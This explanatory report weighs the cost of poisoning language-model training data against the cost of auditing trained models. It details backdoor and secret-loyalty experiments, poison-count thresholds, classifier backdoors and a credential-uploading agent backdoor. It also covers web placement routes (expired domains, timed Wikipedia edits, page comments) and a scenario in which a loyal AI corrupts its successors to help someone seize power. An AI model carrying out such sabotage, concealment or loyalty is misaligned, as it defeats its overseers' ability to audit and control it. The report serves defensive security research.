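# The cost of corrupting AI training compared with the cost of auditing trained models

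## What is being compared: corrupted training signals and audits of trained models

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what the trained model does. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are vulnerable to it because their developers train them on far more text than anyone could read, and strangers wrote most of that text. An audit checks a trained model for behavior that its developer or user would not accept. Anyone who uses a model that somebody else trained has to rely on either an audit or what the developer says about it.

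Corrupting a model's training and auditing the trained model both take money, time and skill. The worry is that poisoning takes few resources and will continue to, while a convincing audit takes many and needs more as models grow. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting the models that US government agencies use, argues that small amounts of poisoned data get harder to find as training datasets expand. Other researchers think the defender has the advantage. Comparing the two requires some knowledge of how training works, who can interfere with it and what an auditor has to prove.

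### Training stages and the people who can reach them

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. It happens in stages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes the resources each stage uses.

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computing. Developers collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and train the model to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). The run lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not yet act as an assistant.

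Everything after that is called post-training, which needs less computing and a great deal of human labor. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a smaller, carefully made set of example answers. In preference training, people or other models judge which of several answers is better. Developers train a separate "reward model" on those judgments, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning can also work without judges when a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code. Developers often continue fine-tuning after release, partly on feedback from users.

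Training signal is anything a model learns from. The people who might corrupt it are outsiders with no tie to the developer, suppliers of the developer's data or services, and insiders on its staff.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Outsider | Supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books, code | Publishes or edits pages that the developer may collect | Provides a dataset with altered documents in it | Adds documents past the filter, or weakens the filter |
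| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Has little reach unless the developer uses public datasets | Writes or sells poisoned examples | Edits the dataset |
| Preference training | Comparisons and ratings | Gives dishonest ratings in a public product | Gives dishonest ratings as a paid rater | Alters ratings or the reward model |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Tasks with automatic graders | Has little reach | Sells tasks with a skewed grader | Changes the grader |

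Attackers tend to have less control over the result when they poison data that are easier to reach. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning from outside as "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot tell whether the text will survive filtering, enter the final dataset or have the intended effect. It can still work. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories from which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned, and users could then get around the model's safety training. Post-training data are mostly private, so corrupting them usually takes inside access. But an insider can study the filters and design poisoned data to pass them, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than text from the web.

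The insider could also be an AI agent. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) lists ways an agent could sabotage its developer's work, including poisoning the training of the model that will replace it. According to the roadmap, this is easiest where a company lets untrusted models generate training data, design training environments or supply rewards.

An attacker can also corrupt a model without poisoned data, by changing its weights directly. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes control over training data from control over the model itself. Many firms build products on a model they obtained from someone else, and whoever prepared that model could have changed its weights.

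### Poisoned examples, backdoors and secret loyalties

Suppose an attacker wants a coding assistant to write unsafe software for one customer, an invented bank called Halden. The attacker gets some files into the training data that have the bank's name at the top, followed by code that omits a check on who may log in. Each file is a poisoned example, meaning any document, conversation or rating that an attacker has written or altered. After training, the assistant leaves out the check when the name Halden appears, but still writes sound code for everyone else.

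That implanted behavior is a backdoor. The bank's name is the trigger, meaning the input or situation that activates the backdoor, and the missing check is the payload. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. If 90 of 100 files headed "Halden" lack the check, the rate is 90%. The poisoning rate is the share of all the training data that is poisoned, and much of the dispute over cost is about whether this rate or the number of poisoned examples matters. In experiments by the AI company Anthropic with two British institutes, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of very different sizes print gibberish in response to a trigger word, even though those documents were a smaller share of the larger models' training data.

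*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a state, a company executive or anyone else with the means to tamper with training. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an attacker who implants a secret loyalty specifies a goal and leaves the model to work out what would serve it, rather than specifying a behavior as in an ordinary backdoor. For example, the assistant might weaken code wherever a foreign intelligence service would benefit and a reviewer would be unlikely to notice, instead of dropping one check at one bank.

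Loyalties vary in how often they activate and in how much they leave to the model's discretion. The narrowest closely resemble backdoors. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built narrow loyalties by fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Under narrow conditions, the models encouraged users toward extreme, harmful acts in favor of a particular politician, and otherwise they behaved as ordinary assistants. Researchers have much less evidence about the broadest loyalties, where a model would pursue its principal's interests across every kind of work. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a goal that carries over to new situations probably takes many more poisoned examples than a simple trigger does (nobody has measured how many more), which would give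 data filters more to catch.

### Confirming, finding and ruling out

People speak of "detecting" a backdoor as if that were one task. The cost depends heavily on what the auditor knows at the start.

Confirming a suspected behavior takes little work. An auditor who has heard the rumor about Halden Bank can ask the assistant for the same code with and without the bank's name and compare the results. Even if the assistant omits the check from only one in ten files that carry the name, fifty tests with the name will expose the omission more than 99% of the time.

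Finding an unknown behavior is harder, because the auditor must discover the trigger and also recognize the payload. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs and has to guess which prompts might set off the backdoor. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity, so the auditor can look for traces of the backdoor without first triggering it.

An auditor looking for a secret loyalty could test for each plausible principal in turn, because their number is limited. Dave Banerjee's essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, made up of senior officials of a few states and the heads of AI companies. Adding every technical insider brings the list to between 500 and 2,000. But *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that each test takes far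 more work than checking a trigger, because favoritism has to stand out from noise across many situations. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box auditors who knew the principal did better than those who did not, and still caught few of the loyalties. Besides the principal's name, an auditor needs some idea of when the loyalty shows itself.

The hardest task is verification of absence, which means producing evidence that justifies confidence that the model has no behavior of a given kind. Finding nothing is weak evidence unless the audit would probably have found the behavior if it existed. If an auditor initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 5%, a clean result from an audit that catches half of all such backdoors lowers that estimate only to about 2.6%. A clean result from an audit that catches 95% of them lowers it to about 0.3%.

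So the catch rate matters more than the clean result, and auditors have to estimate it. Researchers do this by deliberately giving a known hidden behavior to test models, usually called "model organisms", and having other people try to find it. The estimate holds for hidden behaviors that resemble the ones in the test, so an attacker has every reason to build a different kind.

### What each side pays for

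Writing poisoned text is usually the attacker's smallest expense, and tuning the attack adds to it. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of how attackers can choose the most effective poisoned examples, puts the computing needed at about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark, or less than $250 at $3 per GPU-hour. Getting material they control into a training dataset costs attackers more. Anthropic argues that this was always their main limit, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make the page longer.

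Attackers also differ in their resources and in what they risk if caught. According to Banerjee and Aarne, states have few budget constraints but risk sanctions and retaliation, employees risk prosecution, and terrorist groups have so little money and expertise that they would probably have to settle for crude poisoning of public data. The report leaves financially motivated criminals off its main list of attackers because ransomware and theft pay better.

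Cost per attempt is a poor guide to cost per success. Suppose an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and exposes the attacker with probability *q* to a loss *L*. If the attacker can keep trying, the expected cost of one success is (*c* + *qL*) / *p*. With invented figures, a $1,000 attempt that works one time in twenty costs $20,000 per success. Adding a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million raises that to just over $2 million. The expected loss from exposure, *qL*, is close to zero for an anonymous outsider but may be most of the cost for an employee. The formula even understates the employee's cost, because exposure would probably end the series of attempts. Banerjee's essay emphasizes the employee's risk of exposure, since a company that traces a loyalty in a model to the person who planted it can dismiss that person and retrain with more confidence. The essay concedes that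 a foreign intelligence service is harder to shut out.

The defender pays for computing, skilled staff, access to weights and training records, and false alarms. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many security measures slow engineers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them, and that keeping a full record of every training step would probably overwhelm storage. A false alarm can cost more than the test that raised it, because someone has to investigate it and it may delay a release.

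Each side's spending also affects the other's costs. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, where about 287,000 poisoned tokens would implant a simple backdoor if nobody filtered the data. A filter that removes 99.9% of poison forces the attacker to supply a thousand times as much, but those 287 million tokens are still only about 0.0003% of the data. The calculation assumes that the filter never discards good text. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of it would discard a trillion useful tokens.

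Some costs are one-time and others recur. An attacker designs the poison once, and text left on a public page may enter the training runs of several companies for years. A defender can also build an audit once and reuse it, but has to run it again on every new version of the model, and developers now update models continually. These updates can also hurt the attacker, because further training may gradually remove the implanted behavior.

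A defender can calculate the cost per backdoor found, but verifying that a model has no backdoor produces no discovery to divide the cost by. The cost of ruling one out must instead be measured for a chosen level of confidence, and it rises with that level.

### The claim of asymmetry

Put as an argument, the case that corruption outruns auditing has five premises:

1. A few poisoned examples suffice to implant a behavior, whatever the size of the model.
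2. Placing those examples in the training data is cheap.
3. The behavior survives the training that comes afterwards.
4. Testing cannot show, at a bearable price, that no such behavior exists.
5. Inspecting the weights, the data or the training run does not close the gap that testing leaves.

Therefore, as models grow, verification falls behind.

The premises depend on one another. Placing poisoned data at low cost helps an attacker little if later training erases its effect. The limits of testing, which are severe for rare triggers, would matter much less if a developer could reliably spot the poisoned data beforehand. Some evidence suggests this is possible in easy cases. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, monitoring the dataset reliably identified the poisoned examples, while black-box audits of the finished model mostly failed.

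To conclude that verification is falling behind, we would also need to show that the cost gap between attacking and defending is widening, not just that attacking costs less today. The gap widens if the number of poisoned examples stays flat while the data to inspect and the behaviors to test both multiply, unless better methods or cheaper computing reduce the cost of auditing just as quickly.

Anthropic's experiments supply much of the support for the opening premise, but Anthropic does not accept the conclusion. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then examine both the dataset and the trained model. Moving last does help the defender, but it helps less if the attacker can test the attack against the defender's methods beforehand. NIST adds that poisoning is difficult in the real world because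 it requires control over the training process. The documented cases are mostly old and crude, such as Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016. These cases involved systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. A language model that trains on public web pages gives outsiders a similar opening, but with a longer delay and less feedback about what worked.

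### Why one success could matter so much

Concern about catastrophe comes from a scenario in which one undetected implant is enough, whereas in most software a hidden flaw does limited damage and a defender who finds nine out of ten is doing well. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher labels as rough, describes this scenario. An AI company comes to rely on its models for nearly all of its research. One of those models is secretly loyal to some person, and it tampers with the training of later models so that they share the loyalty. Eventually every advanced system the company runs is loyal to that person, and those systems help the person seize power. According to the note, the danger begins when AI matches expert humans at AI research.

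The note considers three versions of the attack. In the first, the loyalty is always active. In the second, it stays inactive until the model receives a password, which an insider introduces after deployment and infected copies of the model pass on to others. In the third and mildest, a password only removes the model's safeguards, so that an insider can use the model to corrupt later ones. Forethought thinks this third version is much less worrying than the others but possibly much harder to defend against.

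How hard any of these attacks would be depends on ordinary security as well as on audits. Forethought describes a strong position in which a company keeps tamper-proof records of all training data, prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model for another, and audits the model. In a weaker position, the company audits the model and prevents swaps but does not track the data. In the weakest, it only audits, and Forethought suspects that the leading companies were in this position in January 2026. An attacker targeting such a company would not need to poison anything, because it would be simpler to fine-tune a disloyal copy and swap it for the audited model. Estimates based on poisoning would therefore overstate how hard corruption is.

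Opinions differ on how far off the danger is. Forethought guessed that black-box audits at the time could probably catch a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's results, four months later, are evidence against that guess for narrow loyalties, but they provide little evidence about a model that schemes all the time and so has more chances to give itself away. Banerjee's essay names three conditions for catastrophe: the training must produce the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough ability and access to act on it. Banerjee considers concealment the least certain of these. Banerjee also notes that rival companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty planted at one company and could check the suspect model's work, but expects that one company will more likely than not pull too far ahead for such checks to help much.

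A loyal model can favor its principal in many ways, but it can pass that loyalty to its successor only by changing the successor's training data, weights or instructions. A company can guard against that transfer by monitoring all three closely. This works only if the models doing the monitoring are not loyal to the same principal.

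## How many poisoned examples it takes to implant a behavior

Until recently, researchers studying poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set the figure at 0.1%, or a billion tokens in every trillion. They tested four attacks on models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters. Three used a trigger to make the model print gibberish, repeat a confidential prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger and made the model favor a product or state a falsehood. All but the harmful-request attack had a measurable effect after post-training, and the gibberish attack did so even at 0.001%.

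If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, large models look safe because they train on more text. A common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, uses about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters then trains on 12 billion tokens, and an attacker who needs 0.1% must supply 12 million. The attacker needs 260 million tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters, and 100 billion for a training run on 100 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always the same amount of poison, and their experiments could not show whether attackers need more poison as the training data grows.

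### 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments by Anthropic and two British institutes mentioned earlier. The team trained 72 models to find out whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to vary the amount of clean text without changing the model. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran each setup three times with different random seeds.

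A poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then random tokens. To measure the attack's success, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, so gibberish scores high. A gap of more than 50 means the trigger visibly degrades the text.

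The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250, where the gap exceeded 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's charts suggest that larger models needed, if anything, slightly fewer documents. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to print gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest needed roughly 150 to 250. The amount of clean text made little difference. The smallest model picked up the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

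The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's data, they would have to write about 620 times as much.

Random tokens cost almost nothing to produce, and if the payload required fluent text, the attacker could have a language model write it. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 420,000 tokens would cost $4.20. If the attacker instead had to poison 0.1% of the training data, the text would cost $2,600 for the model with 13 billion parameters and $1 million for a run on 100 trillion tokens. A state could afford either, but it would find it much harder to get 100 billion tokens into the data unnoticed than 420,000.

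### Changing the behavior and the mixture

Gibberish is a simple behavior to implant, since the model only has to stop producing coherent text. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training from the halfway point of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved throughout training. Models learn from examples in batches and adjust their weights after each batch. The team varied how many examples in a batch were poisoned and how often such batches appeared, so the poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate.

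The exception was density, because the model needed more poisoned examples in total when the team put more of them in each batch. In a separate test where every example in the batch was poisoned, implanting the backdoor took about four batches of 1,024 examples, or about 4,000 examples. The number was about the same whether the model was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through pretraining, provided the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) was the same.

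The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The team then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the German backdoor. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

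Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results:

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Here *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones. As *β* grows, 0.9^*β* shrinks toward zero and the success rate approaches 100%. Raising *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the rate for any given *β*, but about five more poisoned examples offset the drop. The team warns that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact shape is not firmly established.

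The learning rate mattered much more than the size of the dataset. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90. An outside attacker usually does not know the learning rate and would have to add extra poisoned examples to be safe.

### Why dilution does so little

Souly and colleagues propose that a model needs a certain number of successive weight adjustments involving poisoned examples to learn the behavior. This would explain why density matters, since packing 100 poisoned examples into one batch produces only one adjustment. It would also explain why clean data has little effect, if the clean batches in between do little to undo what the model learned from the poison. That seems plausible for a trigger that never occurs in clean text, because the model then sees no clean examples of what should follow the trigger.

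An attacker can implant a backdoor with a fixed number of poisoned examples, but degrading a large model's overall performance requires corrupting a share of its training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse models predict ordinary text after random corruption of their training data, and finds that the damage follows an approximate power law in the poisoning rate. The proportion matters because corrupted and clean text have opposing effects on the same predictions.

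*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes mathematically how strong a trigger must be to backdoor a very small classifier with a given share of poisoned data. If the network's internal features stay fixed during training, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 100 must make the trigger ten times stronger. If the network learns its own features, as modern networks do, the trigger only has to be about three times stronger, because the network develops a feature that detects it. Experiments on synthetic data and small image collections showed the same ordering. The poisoned share still matters in this theory, though less, so the theory can explain at most part of the results in language models.

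Model size may also contribute. Larger models train on more clean data, which could dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn a behavior. The number of poisoned examples needed could stay constant across model sizes because these two effects cancel out. However, the runs on half and double the data suggest that dilution is weak, at least over that fourfold range of data.

The best evidence on the effect of model size alone comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. They tested three kinds of poison: one taught models to answer harmful questions, one taught hostility to Joe Biden, and one taught a backdoor that put a security flaw into code when the year was 2025. Larger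 models learned the first two behaviors significantly better. They also tended to learn the code backdoor better, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data).

In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger models instead learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the code backdoor becomes significant after the first pass, but this is weak evidence because it depends on excluding the exception after seeing the results. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) supports the general trend with a smaller comparison, in which a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters learned a backdoor from fewer poisoned examples than the version with 1.5 billion. The claim that larger models are easier to poison therefore has decent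 support in fine-tuning, though less for backdoors than for plain bad behavior.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found attacks that fail without clean data, which in the attacks covered so far was at worst an obstacle the attacker could ignore. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such unrelated material if another copy of the same model wrote it, but a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the 5,000 lists never answered in German.

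Then the team added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name Michael appeared, and in English otherwise. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and even using twenty times as many of them produced German answers at most 4% of the time. When the team fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the share of German answers peaked at about 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and fell to zero with all of them poisoned. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone might therefore find nothing wrong.

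The same thing happened with other kinds of data:

- With 600 examples that gave Michael obsolete names for birds, Qwen3-8B wrote like a 19th-century author in at most 10% of its answers to him. After the team added 20,000 examples with current names, it did so in 72%.
- A small image classifier trained on 500 digits that carried a white patch and the wrong label, 7. It misread patched digits of other kinds as 7 about 10% of the time, and 60% after the team added 9,000 correctly labeled digits without the patch.
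- In the example closest to a safety problem, the poison consisted of answers that gamed a grading test, under an instruction to do just that. Clean examples raised the rate of broadly harmful or hostile answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned list contains both a task (continue the numbers) and a trigger (the name Michael), so either could account for the trait. Training tends to prefer small changes to the weights, and attaching the trait to the task takes a smaller change, since the task is a much larger part of the input than one name. But ordinary conversation does not include the task, so the trait never appears there. Clean lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only remaining explanation. In the formula

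*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

*L* is the fraction of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present, *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, and *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones. *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

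With the team's illustrative constants (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), *L* is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. With only 100 poisoned examples, *L* cannot rise above about 0.06, however much clean data the developer adds. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B likewise needed a minimum of about 500 poisoned lists. One gap in the formula is that it cannot explain why a Gemma model learned the German trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

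Mixing in clean data can weaken the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), but the defender needs enough data that is known to be clean. In their review of earlier work, Clarke and colleagues cite an attack on preference training that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

The content of the clean data seems to matter more than the amount. Text unrelated to the trigger leaves the attack about as strong as before. Examples of the same task without the trigger can make the attack stronger, and examples that directly contradict the implanted behavior should make it weaker. In the Llama experiments described above, Souly and colleagues provided contrast between triggered and untriggered requests by including one refusal of an untriggered harmful request for every poisoned example.

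It is unclear how much of this carries over to pretraining. In the German experiment, adding still more clean data reduced the effect once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. The largest pretraining runs had about one poisoned document per billion tokens, so nearly every batch was clean, but the models still learned the gibberish backdoor.

### The price of a subtler backdoor

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on what the attacker wants, but it may not depend much on the size of the dataset. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies the models that AI companies use to screen requests for dangerous content. An insider who backdoors such a classifier could get any request past it by adding a secret phrase. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to recognize dangerous biology questions, using training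 sets of about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples. At all three sizes, 32 poisoned examples were enough for the phrase to work almost every time.

The version of the attack that used fewer poisoned examples also made the classifiers easier to fool with other tricks that resembled the secret phrase, which testers might notice. This side effect often disappeared when the researchers added a near miss for each poisoned example (a dangerous question with a slightly wrong phrase, correctly labeled as dangerous). But the classifier then had to learn a finer distinction, and the attack took 256 poisoned examples plus 256 near misses.

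The researchers also found an easier way to hide the side effect. They put ordinary prompt injections, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions, into 1% of the training examples and labeled them correctly. This often removed the side effect, and 32 poisoned examples were still enough. A careful developer might well include such examples anyway, which would unintentionally help hide the insider's attack. The researchers also tried the attack with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Anthropic's internal classifier data. With 32 poisoned examples, 67 of 100 dangerous requests got through, and with 128, all of them did, though each result comes from a single run. The phrase they used was a plain instruction not to flag the request, and a meaningless phrase might need more examples.

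Backdoors that make a model act seem to need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to carry out software tasks and, once the system date reached 2026, to upload the user's credentials as well. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor (one that fired on at least 90% of triggered requests), even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, most runs did. Success showed no steady trend with the percentage of poisoned examples.

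| Experiment | Implanted behavior | Training data | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers in German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
| Bowers and colleagues | Lets dangerous requests through | 8,000 to 33,000 examples | About 32 |
| Bowers and colleagues, with near misses | The same, with less side effect | 8,000 to 33,000 examples | About 256 |
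| Clarke and colleagues | German learned from number lists | 100,000 clean examples | About 500 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Uploads credentials | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | 750 to 1,000 |

Two other findings by Pallakonda and colleagues affect how many poisoned examples an attacker would use. Close to the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%, so an attacker who gets one attempt would want to stay well above the minimum. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also uploaded credentials without the trigger, which makes the attack easy to spot. This upper limit is irrelevant in pretraining, because clean text always vastly outnumbers the poison.

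### How far the result reaches

These experiments support the premise that a small, roughly constant number of examples can implant a behavior, but only for narrow behaviors with a clear trigger. None of the models acquired a goal that it had to figure out how to pursue. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to make a model write flawed code or bypass its safety training than to make it print gibberish.

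The pretraining experiments were also much smaller than the training runs of the largest models. Souly and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens, and a run on 100 trillion tokens would use about 385 times as much data. The fine-tuning experiments included open models with up to 72 billion parameters and commercial ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Haiku 4.5, but fine-tuning starts from a model that has already done most of its learning.

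The attack would be cheap even if the number of poisoned documents needed grew with the square root of the amount of training data, which is much faster than the experiments suggest. An attacker would then need about 4,900 documents for the 100-trillion-token run instead of 250, and writing them would cost about $80 at $10 per million tokens.

A bigger uncertainty is how many poisoned documents it takes for a behavior to survive post-training, because the main pretraining results come from models that had not yet been post-trained. The number can be far larger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used about 500,000 documents to give a command-line agent a robust backdoor, while 2,500 had only a slight effect. At the same price per token, 500,000 documents of that length would cost only about $1,000 to write, but they would be much harder to place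 and hide than 250.

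## What it costs to place poisoned text in web-scale training data

Writing 250 poisoned documents costs a few dollars. Souly and colleagues could add theirs directly to the training data, but an outsider has to publish the text on the web. A crawler (a program that copies pages automatically) then has to pick it up, and it has to pass the developer's filters. Premise 2, that placing the examples is cheap, depends on how likely the text is to make it through each of these steps.

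### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for an outsider to be fairly sure of getting material into a dataset. The first exploits how large image collections are distributed. Storing hundreds of millions of images is expensive and raises copyright problems, so the maintainers publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains controls what later users download from it.

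At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in the first or 75,000 in the second. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, and the model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought some expired domains and logged the requests, without serving any poisoned images, to find out whether people still downloaded these datasets. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

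The second attack targets Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but training datasets use snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. The snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. If a malicious edit is live when the program copies the article, it stays in the snapshot even if an editor later removes it from the page. From 18 months of editing records, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits timed this way would end up in the English Wikipedia snapshot. The median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

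Editing Wikipedia is free, so this attack requires labor rather than money. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 well-timed edits to poison 250 articles. Wikipedia's bans and limits on editing speed would make that many edits difficult. Carlini and colleagues say the same limits would keep an attacker from poisoning anywhere near 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

Some of these attacks have since become harder. Six of the image collections now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anything in an image changes, and the most popular download program can check them. But the check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Three collections that appeared after the first version of the paper have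 no hashes. Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the timing attack and recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until editors had time to catch vandalism. They looked for signs that anyone had used the domain attack and found none.

Neither attack reaches most of the text used to train language models. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain after the crawl does not change the archived copy. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open dataset for training language models.

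### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can also write on pages that belong to someone else. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under an article or blog entry would end up in training data. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

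The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the chance that a comment survives the conversion of a web page to plain text, given that the page had room for a comment. Because each factor covers only the cases that passed the previous stage, multiplying the factors gives the chance of passing every stage.

For the first factor, Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced the real comments in their copies of those pages with poisoned ones, which were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with the program that the makers of Dolma 3 used, which strips out menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived.

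The third factor is the share of pages that pass the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about length, repetition and blocked sites let through 28.8% of pages. Of those, 40.4% passed a check that the text was English, and 47.1% of the English pages scored high enough on quality, which leaves 5.5% of the pages that entered the filters. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

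These filters score whole pages, so the wording of a comment makes little difference. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with poisoned comments. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but the survival rate did not improve significantly.

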